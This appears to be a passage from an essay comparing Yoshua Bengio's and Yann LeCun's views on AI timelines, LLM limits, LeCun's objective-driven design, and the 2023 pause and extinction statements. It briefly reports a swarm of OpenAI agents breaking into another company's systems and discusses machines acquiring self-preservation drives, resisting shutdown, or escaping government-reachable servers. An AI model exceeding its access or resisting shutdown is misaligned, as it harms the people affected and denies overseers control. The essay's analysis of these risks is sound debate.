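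Bengio knows that psychology can't settle who is right, and he asks people on both sides to examine why they feel certain. If LeCun would find Bengio's conclusions painful, that might explain why he rejects them, but it isn't evidence for or against them.

### Checking the forecast

Counted from 2023, the forecast of 5 to 20 years covers 2028 to 2043. That period has not begun, so nobody can check the forecast yet, but it can be compared with what others expected.

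The group AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at the main machine learning conferences. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, it asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. AI Impacts asked again in the autumn of 2023, and the combined forecast of the 2,778 researchers who replied put the 50% date at 2047. The researchers' forecast had shortened by 13 years, while Bengio's had shortened by something like 35.

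Answers in the same survey also depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when machines could fully automate every occupation, respondents forecast a 50% chance by 2116, almost 70 years later than for every task. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, and a researcher who answered them consistently would give similar dates.

The middle of Bengio's range is about 2033, 14 years before the AI Impacts date for every task. He was at least 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2043, but the experts' combined answer of 2047 made it more likely than not that he would be wrong. Experts can also predict progress too late. By Bengio's account, ChatGPT came at least 10 years before most of them expected anything so competent. On this evidence, his central guess is defensible, but it is much harder to justify 90% confidence in the range.

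People who run AI companies tend to name earlier dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in February 2026 that artificial general intelligence was about five to eight years away, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, who like Hassabis needs investors to believe in rapid progress, has predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

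Bengio's later statements are less exact. According to the summary in Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years* (2026), in January 2026 he described a range of outcomes, from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unforeseen limits. The fast end of his 2023 range was also five years away, so it had moved from 2028 to 2031. This comparison is only rough, because "most human tasks" is a different target and he gave no probabilities. He also allowed again for unforeseen obstacles, which his 2023 range had nearly excluded.

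A month later he questioned whether a date made sense at all. At a summit in India he said that AI had become "jagged", extremely good at many complex tasks and bad at many simple ones. If it stayed that way, he said, there would be no single moment when it reached human level, and the idea was now "meaningless". A system might be dangerous in the wrong hands while remaining stupid in other ways. He had already written in the FAQ that an AI doesn't have to beat people at everything to do great harm, so his worry doesn't depend on there being such a moment. But if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 and still fails at some easy ones in 2045, it will be hard to say whether his forecast was right.

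His ranking of the dangers also changed. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview recorded in April 2026, in which he said that a small group using AI to seize lasting power was probably more likely than loss of control. He explained that he now saw a way to prevent unintended loss of control. In September, after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken into another company's systems, he told AFP that people like him had "been expecting this for a long time". He had worried about autonomous agents since Auto-GPT appeared in 2023, and that worry had never depended on when he expected human-level AI to arrive.

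## Why ChatGPT did not change LeCun's view

In January 2023, while Bengio was still testing ChatGPT and growing more impressed with it, LeCun said that its underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative". According to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, he said this because many companies and research labs had recently built similar tools. *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’* (Carpenter, 2023) called this explanation incomplete. LeCun worked for Meta and had a motive to play down a competitor's product.

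He gave a fuller answer that June to Griffiths, who interviewed the Munk Debate speakers for the Canadian outlet The Hub. LeCun said the public notices progress when a company releases a product, but researchers had been surprised "two or three years ago", when transformers trained to predict the next word began to handle language far better. Progress since then had seemed continuous to him. He granted only that very large models had properties that were "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising".

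Bayes's rule shows how much such a judgement can matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two researchers each give a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) to human-level AI within 20 years. One thinks a chatbot as good as ChatGPT is six times as likely to appear now if human-level AI will arrive in that time as if it won't. Her odds rise to 6 to 4, or 60%. The other thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, so his odds rise to 1.2 to 4, or 23%.

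LeCun may have learned little from ChatGPT because he had already shortened his forecast after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but there is evidence against this. In February 2022, Meta AI was still presenting his world models as a challenge for the coming decades. Bengio had also seen the earlier models, and had discussed GPT-3 with LeCun in their Turing lecture, yet ChatGPT surprised him.

A better explanation is that LeCun considered fluent text weak evidence of intelligence, regardless of when machines learned to produce it. In a July 2025 talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he called language "simple" because it has a finite number of words, which makes the next one fairly easy to predict. People are also used to judging one another's intelligence by how they speak. In an April 2026 lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses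 a new approach to AI* (2026), he said systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

His point about innovation is weaker than it looks, though. Because ChatGPT's method was old, the improvement came from size, data and further training, which was some evidence that more of the same would bring more improvement. If ChatGPT had depended on a new idea, its success would have been evidence for that idea more than for scaling. LeCun's view therefore depended on his several other reasons for thinking that the improvement would stop short of human-level AI.

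### What text leaves out

In his 2022 paper, LeCun wrote that LLMs had picked up a surprising amount of background knowledge, but that much of common sense appears in no text at all. People get it from dealing with the physical world. Few of them ever write down how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, because every reader already knows. He concluded that an LLM's common sense is shallow and can come apart from reality. In March 2023 he argued the affirmative side in a New York University debate, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*

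LeCun later quantified this argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard. He estimated that an LLM trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes per second, the child receives more than 1,000 trillion bytes in that time, about 50 times as much as the LLM.

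The blog post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks these figures and cites an estimate of the optic nerves' capacity that is ten times lower, which would still leave the child ahead by a factor of five or six. But the post adds that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower. This makes sense, because most of what a child sees at one moment is what she saw a moment before. By July 2025 LeCun was claiming only that a four-year-old had received as much information through vision as the biggest LLMs had from text.

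Counting bytes can't show whether text lacks something essential. A physics textbook takes up less space than a few seconds of video and contains far more physics. People who are blind from birth also acquire common sense, although they still have hearing and touch. LeCun's examples of skill come closer to showing that text lacks something essential. A ten-year-old can learn in minutes to clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher, and in 2024 LeCun knew of no robot that could do it.

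He also doubts that training on video with the same method used for LLMs can make up the loss. An LLM can assign a probability to every word in its finite vocabulary, but nobody can even list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the differences between those frames don't matter.

LeCun's second complaint is that LLMs do not plan. In the Harvard slides he compares them at best to the Wernicke and Broca areas, the brain regions that handle language, and asks what will do the job of the prefrontal cortex. He illustrated the problem in the July 2025 talk with a yes-or-no question. An LLM answering in one word does the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard, because the text passes through a fixed number of layers. A person would think longer about a hard question, imagining different scenarios and comparing them.

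### Why errors should compound

By spring 2023 LeCun was also using an argument about the way LLMs write. A model that produces a wrong token has to carry on from there. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If *e* is the same at every step, whatever came before, and no later token can bring the answer back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

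P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500 (about 375 words), the result is 0.7%. LeCun accepts that training can reduce *e*, but not that it can remove the problem. In the slides, he calls autoregressive LLMs "doomed" and says only a major redesign would fix them.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its assumptions. LeCun himself had doubts about one of them, that errors are independent. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself.

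An LLM can't delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and redo it. If one token in a hundred is wrong and the LLM repairs 90% of these errors, one token in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer rises from 0.7% to about 61%.

The risk also varies from token to token. Sawtell-Rickson gave a small language model the words "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", and it added the company's name, as expected. Much ordinary text is about as predictable. If only 10 of the 500 tokens involve a real choice, and each of those 10 has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, the answer is right about 90% of the time.

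Miranda is mainly interested in systems that include a verifier, a program that checks the model's work. Suppose the model makes a fatal error on 1% of tokens and never repairs one. It would need about 150 attempts, on average, to produce a correct 500-token answer. If a perfect verifier checked the answer every 50 tokens, the model would pass each of the ten stages on 61% of attempts and repeat only the stages it failed. It would then need an average of 16 or 17 attempts of 50 tokens each. Perfect verifiers are rare, but software can run a computer program or check a formal proof. The soundness of legal advice is much harder to check with software.

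LeCun could reply that his *e* already excludes harmless mistakes, including ones the model later fixes, because he counts a token as an error only if it takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The formula still holds under that definition, but nobody can estimate *e* from how often a model makes mistakes. The formula also gives no reason to expect 1% rather than 0.001%, so someone has to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

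METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has measured something close to this. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, though METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

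If a model has a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute's worth of work, its time horizon is inversely proportional to that chance. On that assumption, the rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours means the rate of fatal errors fell by a factor of about 270. LeCun's formula could still have the right form. A model would complete a task ten times as long as its horizon only about once in a thousand attempts, so at any given time there would be long tasks that it nearly always fails. But the horizon has grown a lot in three years, and the formula sets no limit on its growth.

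### Objective-driven AI

LeCun wants to redesign AI to be objective-driven, so that a system plans with a world model to satisfy set objectives. The design in his 2022 paper has five modules besides the world model. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and the cost module scores how bad each predicted state would be. The actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

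To make a decision, the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module adds up the costs. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating this until it has a plan with a low cost. It carries out only the first action or two, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers have used this method, model predictive control, for decades, but LeCun's machine would learn its world model from experience.

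Planning like this is slow, so the machine would also train a faster module to imitate its plans, much as drivers learn to change gear without thinking about it. Long plans need several levels of subgoals. In the Harvard slides, someone in an office at New York University wants to be in Paris. To get there he has to reach an airport, and to reach the airport he has to find a taxi, and so on down to walking out of the building. The configurator is supposed to find such subgoals, and LeCun called it the most mysterious part of the design because he couldn't specify how it would do so.

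LeCun proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, for the world model. One network turns a stretch of video into an abstract description, another does the same for the next stretch, and a predictor learns to predict the later description from the earlier one. For video of a road, the descriptions could include the other cars and omit the leaves on the trees. The networks could also give every video the same description, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Training therefore has to favour descriptions that preserve as much information about the video as possible.

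LeCun thinks this design would be safer because the designers could build their requirements into the cost. Besides a cost for failing at the task, it would have guardrails, fixed terms that penalise dangerous states at any point in the plan:

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs of all the predicted states

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot carrying coffee can go through a room where a toddler is playing, which takes 10 seconds, or around it, which takes 14. The penalty is 1 for each second and 100 for knocking someone over. If the world model predicts a 10% chance of hitting the toddler, the short route has an expected penalty of 10 + 10 = 20, compared with 14 for the long one, so the robot goes around. It can make this choice without having been trained on rooms with toddlers.

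Developers have to train an LLM further to discourage bad answers, and a user may still find a request that this training didn't cover. A guardrail would apply to every plan the machine considers, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw. LeCun calls such a machine safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

LeCun doesn't expect engineers to make AI safe on the first try. He told Griffiths that they would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation and switch them off if necessary. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he compared the demand for safe human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one.

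The coffee example also shows where the design could fail. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of hitting the toddler at 1%, the short route has a cost of 11 and the robot takes it. The world model must predict the harm, and the cost module must recognise it. A guardrail, like the penalty on the button in Russell's toy problem, covers only the harm that somebody thought to penalise. The blog post *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's fixed cost module does not resolve this difficulty. According to Digital Watch, LeCun admitted in July 2025 that designing objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem".

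The 2022 paper also seems inconsistent with what LeCun wrote in 2019, when he and Zador argued that machines have no need for a survival instinct. In the paper, he suggests hard-wired costs for physical damage, dangerous surroundings and low energy, and compares them with pain, fear and hunger. A robot that plans to avoid these will plan to keep itself intact. LeCun also suggests a cost that makes people's pain unpleasant to the machine, and designers could give it much more weight than the self-protective costs. Still, his design gives engineers an ordinary reason to install a drive that he had argued machines don't need.

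In 2019 LeCun had also wanted engineers to add terms to a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved. In 2022 he wrote that neither learning nor outside modification must be able to change the hard-wired cost function, so that the machine's behaviour can't drift. That would stop a machine or an intruder from rewriting the function, but it would also preserve the designers' mistakes. The two proposals are compatible if engineers correct the function only between versions, while the machine is off. That depends on the machine letting them switch it off, which LeCun and Russell had argued about.

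LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution, but that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". He ended the interview by saying that he was not worried because he had a solution. Both men relied on their own unfinished research, Bengio when he shortened his forecast and LeCun when he dismissed the danger.

### The concession and the five-year bet

LeCun does not have this confidence in LLMs. He told Griffiths that autoregressive LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who believes scaling will take them to human level should expect them to be unsafe at that level too. He did not believe scaling would get them there.

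This concession is important because LeCun's main argument for safety in 2019 relied on designers to give powerful machines safe objectives. By his own account, an LLM has no such objective for designers to set. It imitates the behaviour in its training data, and they can only nudge it. So if LLMs are the first machines to reach human level, his argument doesn't apply to them, and he and Bengio have much less to disagree about. His lack of concern in 2023 therefore depended on a technical forecast that LLMs would not reach that level or that people would abandon them first.

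He made the second half of that forecast explicit by betting that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that were easier to control and could reason and perhaps plan. The five years end in June 2028, and two-thirds of that time had passed by October 2026.

LLMs have not disappeared, and LeCun's own remarks suggest they are not about to. In July 2025 he said that everybody in the world now used them for something. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, at the university Sciences Po in Paris, he complained that the American and Chinese companies were all in the same trench, competing on the performance of their LLMs, and that none was willing to leave it for fear of falling behind.

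LLMs have also improved at what he said they lacked. When he made the bet, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests planning more directly. It places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the rules and plan its moves. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

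The 37-point difference between those two scores came from changing the software around the same model, so it is hard to say how much of the planning the LLM did. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on LLMs can't plan. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that text teaches too little about the physical world, because neither set of tasks requires acting in it.

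Developers have meanwhile begun training LLMs with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and training makes the chains that end in a correct answer more likely. In the Harvard slides, LeCun had told researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, except for adjusting a machine's world model or cost estimates when a plan goes wrong. He had explained in 2022 that a reward carries very little information, so a system needs enormous numbers of trials to learn from it. This is a good objection to learning from nothing, but it has less force against a model that has already learned a lot from text and only needs to use that knowledge better.

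A chain of reasoning also partly resolves his complaint about fixed computation, since a model can write 20 tokens before an easy answer and 20,000 before a hard one. In July 2025 LeCun said that people do most of their thinking with a mental model of the situation and don't need to write it down. He made an exception for mathematics and perhaps for coding, which is a big exception because METR's tasks consist largely of coding.

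Tool use also makes LeCun's criticism harder to assess. In 2024 he said that LLMs were bad at using tools such as search engines and calculators. An agent built on an LLM can now run a program, read the error message and try again. If the LLM proposes actions and other software tests them, the combined system searches for an answer, which is roughly what LeCun had said was missing, although the LLM itself still produces one token at a time.

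LeCun will probably lose his bet if he meant that people would stop using autoregressive LLMs, which is what he said. He has a better case if he meant that models trained only to predict text and imitate good answers would give way to systems that can reason. That has largely happened, but the reasoning systems were built by adding to the autoregressive design he called doomed.

His later statements make the claim harder to test. The Next Web (2024) quotes him as saying that such systems can never reach human-level intelligence "unless you change the architecture". In July 2025 he said that some system would reach that level, but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". If any system that succeeds no longer counts as an LLM, no result could prove him wrong. The fair test is the feature he named in 2023. If a machine reaches human-level intelligence while generating its reasoning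 and answers one token at a time, he was wrong, even if people no longer call it an LLM.

LeCun has not changed his view so far. At Sciences Po he repeated that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. By then he had more at stake in the claim than in 2023. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build world models at his own company because he considers LLMs a dead end. The company's investors are backing that view, much as LawZero's funders are backing Bengio's view of the danger.

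Alliancy's report ends with a point that is awkward for LeCun. He holds that only an AI superior to people could pose the dangers that others fear, and that LLMs are nowhere near this because they don't understand the physical world. But then the machines to worry about would be those with world models, the kind he intends to build.

### Have his dates changed?

LeCun has never published a forecast as specific as Bengio's 5 to 20 years. He has mostly said when human-level AI will not arrive. In May 2022 he wrote that some of the missing concepts might be "around the corner", but that nobody could predict the date because nobody knew how many were missing. In December 2023, after the head of the chip company Nvidia predicted that AI would match human intelligence within five years, LeCun ruled that out, according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent*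 (2023).

| Date | Source | What LeCun said | Earliest date this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | LeCun | world models are among the main obstacles to progress "over the next decades" | none given |
| June 2023 | Taylor | machines will outsmart people, but not for many years | none given |
| December 2023 | DailyAI | "clearly not in the next 5 years" | December 2028 |
| July 2025 | Digital Watch | at least five years just to be on a good path to human-level AI, and probably more than ten | July 2030 |
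| September 2026 | Alliancy | an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, but not in the next three years | September 2029 |

The last three statements put the earliest date between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2030. LeCun hasn't really kept moving the date back, as a sceptic who says "not for five years" every year would. But each statement gives only a lower limit, and they concern slightly different things. Being on a good path falls short of reaching the goal, and "superior to ours" is a higher bar than human level.

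LeCun's central expectation of when AI will reach human level is harder to pin down, but it has probably moved closer. In 2022 he spoke of decades. Xataka On's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Is Sure About One Thing* summarises an undated interview in which he said that world models might take a decade to reach human level. In July 2025 he said that machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain "possibly within the next decade", but that it would probably take longer because there are always unforeseen obstacles. In June 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who was about to debate him, had already told Griffiths that LeCun had shortened his timelines "a bit". Bengio's Senate testimony a month later suggested the same.

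LeCun did shorten his timeline for human-level AI after ChatGPT, but he still believed that LLMs would not reach that level. He never based the shorter timeline on them, and in 2025 he was still talking about the other methods that researchers would have to invent.

LeCun's ten-year forecast from July 2025 runs to 2035, well within Bengio's range of 2028 to 2043, so their dates now overlap. This did not bring LeCun closer to Bengio's alarm, for reasons he had given Griffiths in 2023. He said that Hinton had cut his forecast from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20 and then suddenly begun to think about the consequences, which LeCun and others had been thinking about for a long time. He also said he did not believe an intelligent machine would necessarily want to dominate. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero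 concerns' about human extinction*.

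## The letters calling for a pause and warning of extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of the largest models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Bengio signed both and LeCun signed neither. But people signed for very different reasons, so a signature is weaker evidence of what someone believed than it seems.

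### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them.

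The letter presents its reasons as questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, or automate every job? Should they develop minds that might eventually replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation? Someone who worried about only one of these could sign. The proposed remedies are just as varied and include tracking large pools of computing power, watermarking synthetic content, and legal liability for harm.

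There was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, which it said most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. The institute admitted that the whole programme would take longer than six months to put in place. It mainly hoped that competing companies would stop racing for long enough to coordinate.

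The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Gary Marcus, who doubts that LLMs lead to human-level AI, signed too, so people who shared LeCun's low opinion of LLMs could still want a pause. Somebody added false names before the official release, and LeCun's name was briefly on the list although he hadn't signed.

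The laboratories did not pause. Two and a half years later, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had made headlines and started a debate but had not affected the industry's pace.

### Why Bengio signed

Bengio advised on the text of the pause letter before signing it. In his April post about the letter, he wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and that "an unexpected acceleration" had changed his mind.

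The speed of AI progress mattered to Bengio partly because societies need time to adapt and parliaments need time to pass laws. Faster progress leaves a longer period in which powerful systems exist without rules to govern them. ChatGPT had also intensified competition between companies. Bengio feared that they would abandon the transparency and open science of the previous decade, and that the least cautious would gain an advantage. He suspected that many people inside the companies would welcome regulation that bound every company equally.

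Bengio was most specific about politics. A machine that can pass for a human can spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion, and he thought increasingly powerful tools might concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries. He called that concentration a danger to democracy, global security and markets, which need competition. He also could not rule out that someone would develop dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future, but he considered that risk harder to predict. He pointed out that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, and said such a claim would be "technically wrong".

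On The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said there was a "non-negligible risk" that the technology could disrupt democracies in the short term. He added that with further advances in the coming years, people could lose control of AI, and the consequences might be worse.

Most of this case for a pause does not depend on a risk of human extinction. But a pause on training GPT-4's successors would not have stopped people from using GPT-4 itself to spread disinformation. The pause made more sense as a way to let laws catch up before the next generation of models arrived. Bengio said the hope of persuading the companies was slim, but that it was worth starting a discussion that involved the whole of society. He compared the letter to efforts against climate change, which people shouldn't give up just because they have achieved too little so far.

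### LeCun's objection to halting research

LeCun explained his refusal in April 2023 in a public conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he argues that halting research is wrong and, separately, that the danger that might justify a halt is not real.

LeCun called the demand for a delay "a new wave of obscurantism". He favoured regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research and development, which produces the knowledge that makes technology better and safer. As a historical example, he cited the printing press, which the Catholic Church feared would destroy society. He granted that the press helped cause about two centuries of religious wars, but it also spread science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire, by his account,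 stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater.

The Ottoman case would be a good argument against a long ban, but the letter asked for at least six months and exempted most research. The European case is also less reassuring than LeCun makes it sound. He can call the overall effect good because Europe recovered from the wars, but people who fear an irreversible catastrophe doubt that there would be a recovery.

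LeCun then weakened his own objection by arguing that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was not research, since the company had become a secretive product developer working mostly for Microsoft. If so, a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would mainly have paused product development, which is much closer to what he was willing to regulate. He would still have disagreed about timing, because he wanted governments to act when a product reaches the public and endangers people, whereas the pause would have stopped developers from training the model.

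Asked what would make a pause a good idea, LeCun said that developers should try a product on a small scale and stop deploying it if it does real harm. Early cars had bad brakes and no safety belts, and people made them safer step by step. This approach works well for frequent, limited harms, but a trial of 10,000 uses would have only about a 10% chance of revealing a disastrous failure that happens once in 100,000 uses.

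Both men compared AI to drugs and aircraft. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* (June 2023) reports that Bengio wanted governments to register AI developers and regulate them much like drug companies and aircraft manufacturers. Drug companies generally have to show regulators evidence that a drug is safe before selling it, and they need permission to test it on people. The comparison therefore supports checks before release and doesn't fit well with LeCun's preference for waiting until harm appears.

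### His objection to the premise of danger

LeCun's other objection was that the letter focused on the wrong machines. He agreed that existing systems had real problems, such as false statements and toxic language, and that it was reasonable to worry about the power of a few companies. But he expected more controllable designs to replace GPT-4's, and he repeated his 2019 view that designers of superintelligent machines would be clever enough to give them good objectives. He had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people "in the next few decades", but he thought that discussing the safety of such a machine before anyone had a blueprint for it was like designing a seat belt for a car that didn't exist.

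These objections are logically independent. Someone could think AI very dangerous and still oppose a pause because it would slow safety research, or think extinction impossible and still support a pause to protect elections. In practice, though, the first objection depends heavily on the second, because how much risk someone should accept to keep research free depends on how much harm the research could do.

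The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for the pause. Scientists who were learning to recombine DNA had halted some experiments, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for containing others. Ng thought the rules had been a good idea, because an engineered virus could escape and no government can switch off a pathogen. He saw no realistic risk that an AI would escape, and he added that a government can make a company shut down its servers. So Ng accepted limits on research where he saw a real danger. His reply about servers assumes that the AI is still running only on computers the government can reach.

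LeCun didn't say whether he accepted Ng's exception for DNA research. He said there was "no intrinsic qualitative difference between AI and previous technological advances", but recombinant DNA was one of those advances, and the researchers working on it paused their own research.

Ng also thought a six-month pause was impractical, given the competition between laboratories and countries, and too short to matter. Six months is 1% of the remaining time if human-level AI is 50 years away, but 10% if it is five years away, the short end of the range Bengio would give that summer. Even in that case, the value of the delay would have depended on what people did with it.

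### What LeCun thought Bengio believed

An audience member asked how to interpret the fact that Bengio had signed and LeCun had not. LeCun replied that Bengio was a very good friend with slightly different political opinions, and that he thought those opinions had led Bengio to sign. LeCun said Bengio considered it "intrinsically bad" for companies to control a technology for profit, and strongly opposed secret research. LeCun also disliked secret research but disagreed with Bengio about profit.

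This was half right. Bengio does complain in his post about lost openness and concentrated power, but he doesn't condemn profit as such, and one of his complaints is that markets need competition. LeCun also left out the reason Bengio had given for changing his mind, the speed of progress. Without that reason, the disagreement looks political, and evidence about AI could not settle it.

LeCun went further in a Facebook discussion that spring, telling the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and had written that nobody could be absolutely certain such tools would never be used in ways catastrophic to society. He added that many risks to civilisation fall short of extinction. He also cited a recent video in which Hinton called it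 "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

LeCun's answer was apparently about Bengio, who he said was worried about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems. LeCun didn't want to speak for him, but doubted that Bengio feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable than people and escapes their control. LeCun called this scenario "Yuddite", combining "Luddite" with the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

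LeCun's reading was defensible given what Bengio had published by then. Bengio's post concentrates on misuse and democracy, and in it he distances himself from much of what "long-termism", a movement that gives great weight to humanity's distant future, has said about existential risk. He thought harm to people alive today was much more tangible. The sentence Aaronson quoted doesn't refute LeCun either, because a person who gave catastrophe a probability of one in a billion would also lack absolute certainty.

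Bengio's post doesn't establish LeCun's claim. Bengio gave no probability of extinction, and he did mention autonomous systems whose behaviour might deviate from human goals. LeCun took the lack of an estimate to mean that Bengio thought the probability was insignificant. Better evidence of Bengio's view appeared within weeks. In May, he published his argument about how a rogue AI might arise, and at the end of that month he signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

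### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date or policy. A short introduction explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the centre wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern, so that everyone would know it, know that the others knew it, and so on. Publishing the names was therefore a large part of the purpose.

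The centre released the statement on 30 May 2023. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and Bengio. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did James Manyika, who later published his conversation with LeCun. The newspaper noted that LeCun had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader from Meta had.

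Neither Hinton nor any of the three company heads is among the prominent signatories whom the Future of Life Institute listed under the pause letter. Someone can consistently call extinction a priority without wanting a pause, because they might expect a pause to fail or prefer to work on safety while building the technology. The company heads also had a commercial interest in both positions, since a pause would have stopped their work and a warning about the power of AI could advertise it. LeCun and Ng had already complained in April that predictions of AI doom were hype. It is much harder to attribute a commercial motive to Bengio, a professor with no large model to sell.

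Anyone who sincerely signed the extinction statement thought the risk was more than negligible, but signers could still disagree widely about how large it was. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore reasonably rank it with pandemics, and someone who puts it at 50% could sign the same sentence. Bengio's signature shows that he took extinction seriously, which LeCun had doubted, but not that he expected it.

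LeCun's missing signature reveals little by itself, since people decline to sign things for many reasons, including their employer's interests. But two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, he called the idea that AI posed a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Fortune (2023), and said experts could be trusted to keep AI safe. By then, many of the experts building it had signed the statement. Their signatures don't prove him wrong, because people may call a problem a priority and then solve it. But they weaken any argument that relies on the experts' confidence, since some of the people he was asking the public to trust had just said they were worried.

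### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another statement, on superintelligence, which it defined as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories that day, and the institute's newsletter later reported almost 65,000. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did people as different as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

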